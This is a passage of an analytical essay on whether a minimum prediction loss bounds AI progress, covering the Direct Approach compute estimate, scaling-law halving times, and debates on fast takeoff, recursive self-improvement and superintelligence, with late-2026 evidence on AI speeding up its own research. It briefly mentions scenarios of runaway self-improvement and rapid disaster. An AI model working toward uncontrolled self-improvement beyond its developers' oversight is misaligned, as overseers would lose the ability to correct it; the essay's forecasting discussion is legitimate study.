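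The critic also doubted that matching the distribution of existing papers measures the ability to discover anything, because important papers go beyond everything written before them. Barnett replied that models can already write original things, such as new poems, and that his real aim was to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long texts. But unlike a new poem, a paper has to make claims that are true as well as plausible.

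This problem is worse for papers that report measurements. Suppose a model has no laboratory and invents its results, but draws them from exactly the range of results that real experiments produce. No judge could distinguish its papers from real ones by their text, but they would be worthless. Barnett simplifies by assuming that truly good, non-fraudulent papers must come from a process that does everything research requires. That is reasonable for a mathematical proof or a working program, because the text itself contains the achievement, but the text of an experimental paper can't show that the experiments took place.

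The threshold is also slightly too lenient. A model that barely meets it, with odds of 100 to 1 after 10,000 tokens, leaves 4.6 nats of evidence in each paper. The model could completely lack a reasoning skill that every paper needs twice, if having the skill would lower the loss by 2 nats each time.

### How loose is the upper bound?

If all these assumptions hold, the Direct Approach gives an amount of computation that would be enough for AI to transform the economy, but less might also be enough. Barnett and Besiroglu note that a model can play Go extremely well in a style clearly unlike a person's. Reproducing human text closely also requires learning spelling habits, favourite phrases and typical mistakes, none of which helps with research. AI could also transform the economy without writing papers.

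In the comments on Barnett's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, one reader called imitation a very inefficient way to train powerful AI and expected developers to switch to something better. The reader thought about 10^29 operations, or 10,000 times GPT-4's computation, was a reasonable guess for what transformative AI would require. Barnett replied that he also adjusted the bound downward, to about 10^32 operations with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude.

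Liu reached a similar conclusion from the cost of training. With a slowdown of 10 and odds of 10 to 1, GPT-4's text should pass as human for about 170 tokens, or 150 words. A paper of 4,000 words is 27 times as long and would take about two billion times the computation. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, that much computation would cost 200 years of world economic output. Epoch's higher estimates of GPT-4's cost raise the figure to more than 800 years. Liu took this as near-certain evidence that the first artificial general intelligence would not be a scaled-up GPT trained only on text, and would need better data, a better architecture or something else.

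The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026 is a good test of how far a model's ability can exceed its skill at imitating people. The proof is correct, but its 17 million lines of Lean are clearly not the work of an unaided mathematician. The model that helped to find it surely used far less computation than the Direct Approach's middle estimate of 3 × 10^34 operations. Anthropic has not published the figure, but at Epoch's 2023 prices, even a $10 billion training run would buy only 4 × 10^27 operations. If algorithms have improved at the rate that Epoch takes from image recognition, that would be equivalent to about 10^29 operations with 2023 methods. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a base model trained with 10^29 operations has a reducible loss of 0.04 nats per token, and an ideal judge would distinguish its text from human writing after about 120 tokens.

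On these assumptions, a model contributed to one of the hardest proofs in mathematics using less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation in the middle estimate. Epoch had expected the bound to be at most a few orders of magnitude too high if language models remained the dominant approach. For mathematics, the gap seems to be larger.

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case because a computer can check the result, and this proof also depended on Levent Alpöge's guidance. Barnett and Besiroglu's threshold was meant for models that could replace scientists in all fields, and one proof does not show how much computation that would take. The amount could be close to what developers already use or many orders of magnitude higher. Because the Direct Approach gives no lower bound, it can't be used to argue that transformative AI is still far away.

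## Does the limit make very rapid progress more or less likely?

The distance to the minimum loss gives no reliable date for human-level AI, but people also use the minimum to argue about what will happen after AI reaches that level. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. It is fast if it takes months or less, and slow if it takes years or decades. Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) opens by describing a widespread belief in the AI world that AI will get better at improving itself and so cause a fast takeoff, or "FOOM".

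Very rapid progress can also be defined by economic growth. A commenter on *Full Transcript*, a 2023 podcast interview with Yudkowsky, summarises Christiano's forecast that the world economy will double in about four years before it ever doubles in one. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades. Progress could be very rapid by the first definition but not by this one, because AI inside one company could become far stronger within months while the economy took years to follow. The arguments about the minimum loss concern the strength of the AI, so the first definition suits them better.

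### A ceiling far above people

Yudkowsky argued in the interview that "humans are not the upper bound", because human brains are not the best possible ones for inventing technology. The minimum loss supports this for text prediction, since a perfect predictor would be far more capable than the people whose writing it learned from. So nothing about the training task makes a model stop at human level, but this doesn't show that AI will pass that level quickly.

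A high limit doesn't by itself determine how fast progress will be. In chess, perfect play is far above human play, and programs have approached it at very different speeds. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and conventional programs have improved gradually since. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned only from games against itself, went from random moves to beating the best conventional program after a few hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. AlphaZero had the same limit as the conventional programs but used different methods and a different amount of computation.

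A high ceiling rules out one kind of slow takeoff, in which models reach human level and stall there. Even a stall might not keep AI as a whole at human level. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news article, the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) argues that growing computation would produce superintelligence even if individual models never got past human level. If 1,000 copies of a human-level system grew tenfold each year, there would be 100 million after five years. The copies could share what they know and think 100 times faster than people. But this route takes years, and the report also lists six obstacles to it. It depends on how quickly people can build computers, not on the minimum loss.

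### How many halvings a year?

The loss falls as a power law, so every halving of the reducible loss multiplies the computation needed by the same large factor. This seems like a reason to expect a gradual approach to the limit. The pace depends on how quickly developers increase the computation used in their largest training runs and how quickly training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, training becomes about 2.8 times as efficient each year.

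With computation growing by a factor of 4.5, the two together are worth a factor of about 12.7 a year. The time for one halving is then

years = ln(computation needed for a halving) / ln(12.7)

The published scaling laws give different costs for a halving, and therefore different times:

| Fit | Computation needed for a halving | Years, from growth in computation alone | Years, with training efficiency as well |
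|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI, MAI-Base-2 | 50 times | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 91 times | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Porian and colleagues | about 1,000 times | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Bu and colleagues, own models | about 2,000 times | 5.1 | 3.0 |

At these rates, developers halve the gap between a model's loss and the theoretical minimum every one and a half to three years. By the reasoning in the Direct Approach, each halving doubles the length of text that a model can write before a judge can tell that a model wrote it, so that length would double at the same rate. The growth estimates are from 2024 and may be out of date. A shortage of human text could slow the later halvings.

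Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. This is the price of running a finished model, not the efficiency of training one. It falls when chips get cheaper, when developers teach a small model to imitate a large one, or when reward training raises a score without lowering the prediction loss. Someone who mistook the 13-fold figure for training efficiency would use Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to predict that the gap between the loss and its minimum halves about every 13 months, instead of every 21.

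The power law also relates the loss to computation, not to time. If AI made research on training methods ten times faster, a year would bring ten years' worth of efficiency gains. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the reducible loss would then halve in about five months even with no new computers, compared with more than four years at the 2024 rate of improvement. If computation also kept growing, the reducible loss would fall to about a sixth of its initial value within a year. So the power law makes takeoff gradual only if research doesn't speed up much.

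Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. The limited computing power would slow this down by restricting how many experiments researchers can run at once, and so would training each new generation, which could take months. Forethought replies that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both could become shorter and shorter.

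Developers can use a gain in training efficiency to reach a lower loss or to shorten the run, but using more of it for one leaves less for the other. If training becomes 91 times as efficient, a run that took 91 days can reach the same loss in one day, or it can still take 91 days and halve the reducible loss. If developers used these gains to produce new generations very quickly, each generation would therefore make less progress towards the minimum.

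### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Even if the loss falls smoothly, important abilities could arrive suddenly, because a skill that matters a lot to a researcher may affect very few tokens. Gradual gains in reliability can also produce a jump in performance on long tasks. If a task has ten steps and any mistake ruins it, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 80% to 99% raises its chance of completing the task from about 11% to about 90%.

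Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, cites evidence that many apparent jumps come from tests with a threshold of this kind, and that on better measures almost all new behaviour emerges slowly. A test that scores each step could therefore give forecasters warning of the jump. The jump still matters, because an employer who needs the whole task done also applies a threshold.

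Automating research could have a similar effect. Suppose AI does its share of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does half the work, the project goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. Going from 90% to 99% might take only a slight improvement in the model, but it would speed up research far more than going from 0% to 50%. In practice, experiments also take time, so the acceleration would be smaller.

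A gradual fall in loss isn't evidence for or against a fast takeoff, since it is compatible with both a fast takeoff and abilities that arrive one by one over decades. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know which abilities speed up AI research and how close models are to having them, and neither depends on the value of the minimum.

### When the tasks run out

Some people, including Gerald Monroe, an engineer who worked on software for running AI models, think that a minimum would stop self-improvement early. Yudkowsky had suggested that the critical threshold might be an AI that can write the next AI. In a 2023 comment on the Bankless interview, Monroe replied that such an AI would improve itself only until it met a bottleneck, such as the available computation, its access to money and robots, or the difficulty of its training tasks. He argued that once it has solved its tasks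 as well as they can be solved, it no longer gets a training signal that would make it more intelligent. He compared this to an amplifier, whose output can't rise above the voltage of its power supply.

Monroe's minimum is the best possible result on a fixed set of tasks that people have written and a program can grade, not the entropy of text. A model can reach this minimum by getting every task right, but it can only approach the entropy of text.

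Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, answered that a human researcher's job of writing the next AI doesn't end when a model has solved its training tasks. Researchers then come up with new tasks, datasets, network designs and training methods, and an AI that can replace them could do the same. Demski agreed that the process would stop somewhere, but said that even if it stopped after five generations, it might do several years' worth of human research in a much shorter time.

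Monroe considered a narrower process, in which a program searches for the best neural network design. A design is a choice of layers and connections, so the program can write each one down as a string of numbers. It would score each design on a large benchmark of tasks at the edge of human ability, including designing a better AI. Monroe expected this search to level off at a "low superintelligence", smarter than people but not overwhelmingly so, because people's limited understanding also limits the tests they can write. He pointed out that playing a perfect game of Go is a different kind of task from organising an invasion.

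Demski accepted that training on a fixed benchmark must end at the minimum loss, but saw no reason for that point to lie just above human level. People invented chess and Go, and programs play both far better than people do. Monroe's own plan included adding tasks to the benchmark whenever the AI failed at something in the real world, which is how engineers already get past this limit. Demski said a capable AI could also suggest harder tasks, much as people set themselves difficult math problems to improve. He also mentioned grokking, in which a network gets much better at new problems long after it has learned to solve all its training problems.

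Monroe objected that a model wouldn't invent a new benchmark by itself, since it only responds to requests and has no lasting goals. This is a reasonable point about safety but a weak argument against rapid progress, because a company that wants a better model can ask the current one for a harder benchmark. Demski had assumed that researchers would do this on purpose.

People can also set tasks far beyond their own ability if checking an answer is easier than finding one, as with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A model that reaches the minimum loss on such tasks can be as far above human level as one that reaches it on human-written text.

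Monroe and Demski disagreed less about speed than it first seems. Monroe conceded that intelligence can gradually reduce each of the barriers he described. Demski declined to defend Yudkowsky's timeline, in which disaster might follow within days. He argued that a mildly superhuman AI could help a company overcome the barriers within about ten years, given that a chip factory takes around three years to build. His case against the barriers as a brake on progress therefore doesn't require a fast takeoff.

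### No examples of far greater minds

Dearnaley argues that a very large base model would be limited by its training text, which contains nothing by anyone far more intelligent than people. The model would portray human writers extremely well, and it might also learn to produce in a single attempt text that took a team many revisions, such as a Wikipedia article. By extrapolating from people with IQs of up to 160, it might manage to portray someone with an IQ of 200, or 240 at a generous guess. But it would never portray someone at 1,000, because such text is far outside its training distribution. Dearnaley uses IQ as a rough scale and doubts that very high values mean much.

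Dearnaley thinks that some effects of greater intelligence are easy to extrapolate, such as working faster, making fewer mistakes and knowing more words. It is much harder to predict abilities that no person has, or how those abilities would combine. It is hardest to predict what someone this intelligent would be like if they had grown up among equals and learned from generations of them.

To go further, the AI would have to write a new training set at its new level, at least as large as the internet, and developers would have to train the next model on it. Dearnaley assumes that an AI k times as intelligent needs k times as many parameters and, by Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, k times as much text. Each token also takes k times as much computation to write, so the total computation grows by k². If the available computing power grows only by a factor of k with each generation, each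 generation takes k times as long as the last. For k = 2, if the first doubling of intelligence takes one year, the next three take two, four and eight years. The new training set might also have to include real experiments, which would take extra time.

Dearnaley admits that he chose the growth rate of computing power to get an interesting result. He thinks that at first, smarter AI would probably improve hardware so quickly that a factor of k² would hardly matter. The factor would slow progress substantially only once chips approached their physical limits and people had found most of the easy improvements in algorithms. By then, AI might already be smarter than anyone who has ever lived, and he expects very fast scientific and economic progress at that stage. His argument is therefore mainly against progress that keeps accelerating without end, and is much weaker against a fast takeoff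 that stops somewhat above human level.

One objection to the post was that text records events as well as opinions, so a good predictor needs to understand politics or biology better than the writers do. This is true of a perfect predictor, but Dearnaley's limit is about the authors it can portray, and people still have to extract the predictor's own knowledge. Another critic pointed out that human-level AI running 10,000 times faster than people could discover entirely new designs within months. Such designs might need far less text, since people become intelligent without reading the whole internet. Dearnaley had anticipated this last point in the post, noting that people also learn from their senses and are born with specialised brain structures. He also argued that a smarter language model doesn't learn more efficiently, because the algorithm that adjusts its parameters can't use the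 reasoning the model has learned.

### Why new data needs checking

A model can't improve just by writing more text and learning from it. A discussion in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* explains that a model is already the best possible predictor of text sampled from its own probabilities. Suppose the model in the kettle example, which gives tea 50%, coffee 30% and soup 20%, writes a million stories. About half of them will mention tea, so the best prediction for these stories is the 50% the model already gives. Its loss on this text is already at the theoretical minimum, 1.49 bits, but it remains just as wrong about real stories, where the frequency of tea is 70%. If the developers repeatedly sample text at a lower temperature and train the model on it, the model becomes more and more certain of tea, whether or not that is correct.

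New text helps if something outside the model selects it. If a model solves a certain kind of problem in 2% of attempts and a program keeps only the correct solutions, the next model can learn from those alone. This text has a different distribution, so the minimum of the loss changes too.

In a postscript, Dearnaley exempted fields in which a computer can check answers quickly and cheaply. He listed mathematics, physical actions in simulated environments and perhaps coding. He expected that AI mathematicians with an IQ of 1,000 might arrive long before equally capable AI scientists, because verifying that scientific research is correct and valuable takes much longer. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis three years later fits this expectation, although one expert's guidance also contributed.

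*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives a more recent version of the brake argument. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but argues that AI can't get good at most tasks without practising them, and that AI companies have no record of people performing most tasks. Text about programming includes the code itself, but text about negotiating or running a company is mostly commentary and advice, and learning from it more efficiently doesn't make up for the missing records.

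Reed doubts that simulations can supply the missing information. Automated researchers in a data centre could write a test of political skill, but they would have no way to find out whether a high score predicts winning elections. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepts on a popular benchmark. Other information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until someone offers them the product. Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields won't come until AI companies deploy their models throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

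This is a better argument than Monroe's because Demski's reply doesn't refute it. An AI that can write harder tasks may still be unable to check the answers. But Reed's argument has a gap, because AI research may not need much contact with the world. Prediction loss on new human text scores a training method quickly and objectively, and it stays useful because no real model reaches the minimum. Automated researchers could keep using it for a long time to make training more efficient. Their models would then learn more of what text contains, faster, and might need less practice in each new field. The main open question is how much less, and Reed doubts that a learning method developed without a varied set of real problems would work well on them.

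### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

All four arguments depend in part on how much AI can speed up its own development. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, says some observers think fully automated AI research is coming and could rapidly accelerate progress, while others see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing tools. Evidence from late 2026 supports parts of both views.

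Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, but people remained involved and there was no significant acceleration across AI research and development as a whole. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computation and organisational investment.

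The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. He said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, had contributed a great deal to the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that AI systems help researchers to design networks, adjust settings, generate training data and find errors in the models that will replace them. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

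These statements are compatible if AI helps with many steps while people and computation still limit the overall pace. The lab could also have sped up since its October report. Kavukcuoglu's remarks are weaker evidence than the report because they include no measurement, and a company can release several versions close together without developing them faster.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* measures one skill that research requires, choosing what to try next. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The result bears directly on Forethought's first obstacle, because better choices get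 more out of a fixed supply of computation. But eight tasks can't represent a whole research programme, and the trend covers only a few doublings.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, drew the strongest conclusion. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 reports that all its authors expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading lab. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Google's October finding, unless the labs differ or the pace changed within weeks. The forecast also depends much more on that estimate than on any scaling law.

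None of these assessments is based on the distance to the minimum loss. Google relied on its capability index and how much people still contribute, Kavukcuoglu on his lab's recent progress, Jaffe and Sherburn on experimental results, and the AI Futures Project mainly on the speed of research at one lab.

The loss could still help show whether AI is greatly accelerating research on training methods. If it is, the computation needed to reach a given loss should fall much faster than the 2.8-fold a year estimated in 2024. Magic's model nearly matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss on research papers with about a fiftieth of the computation, a reduction that would take almost four years at that rate. But this compares two companies' methods on one kind of text, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI.
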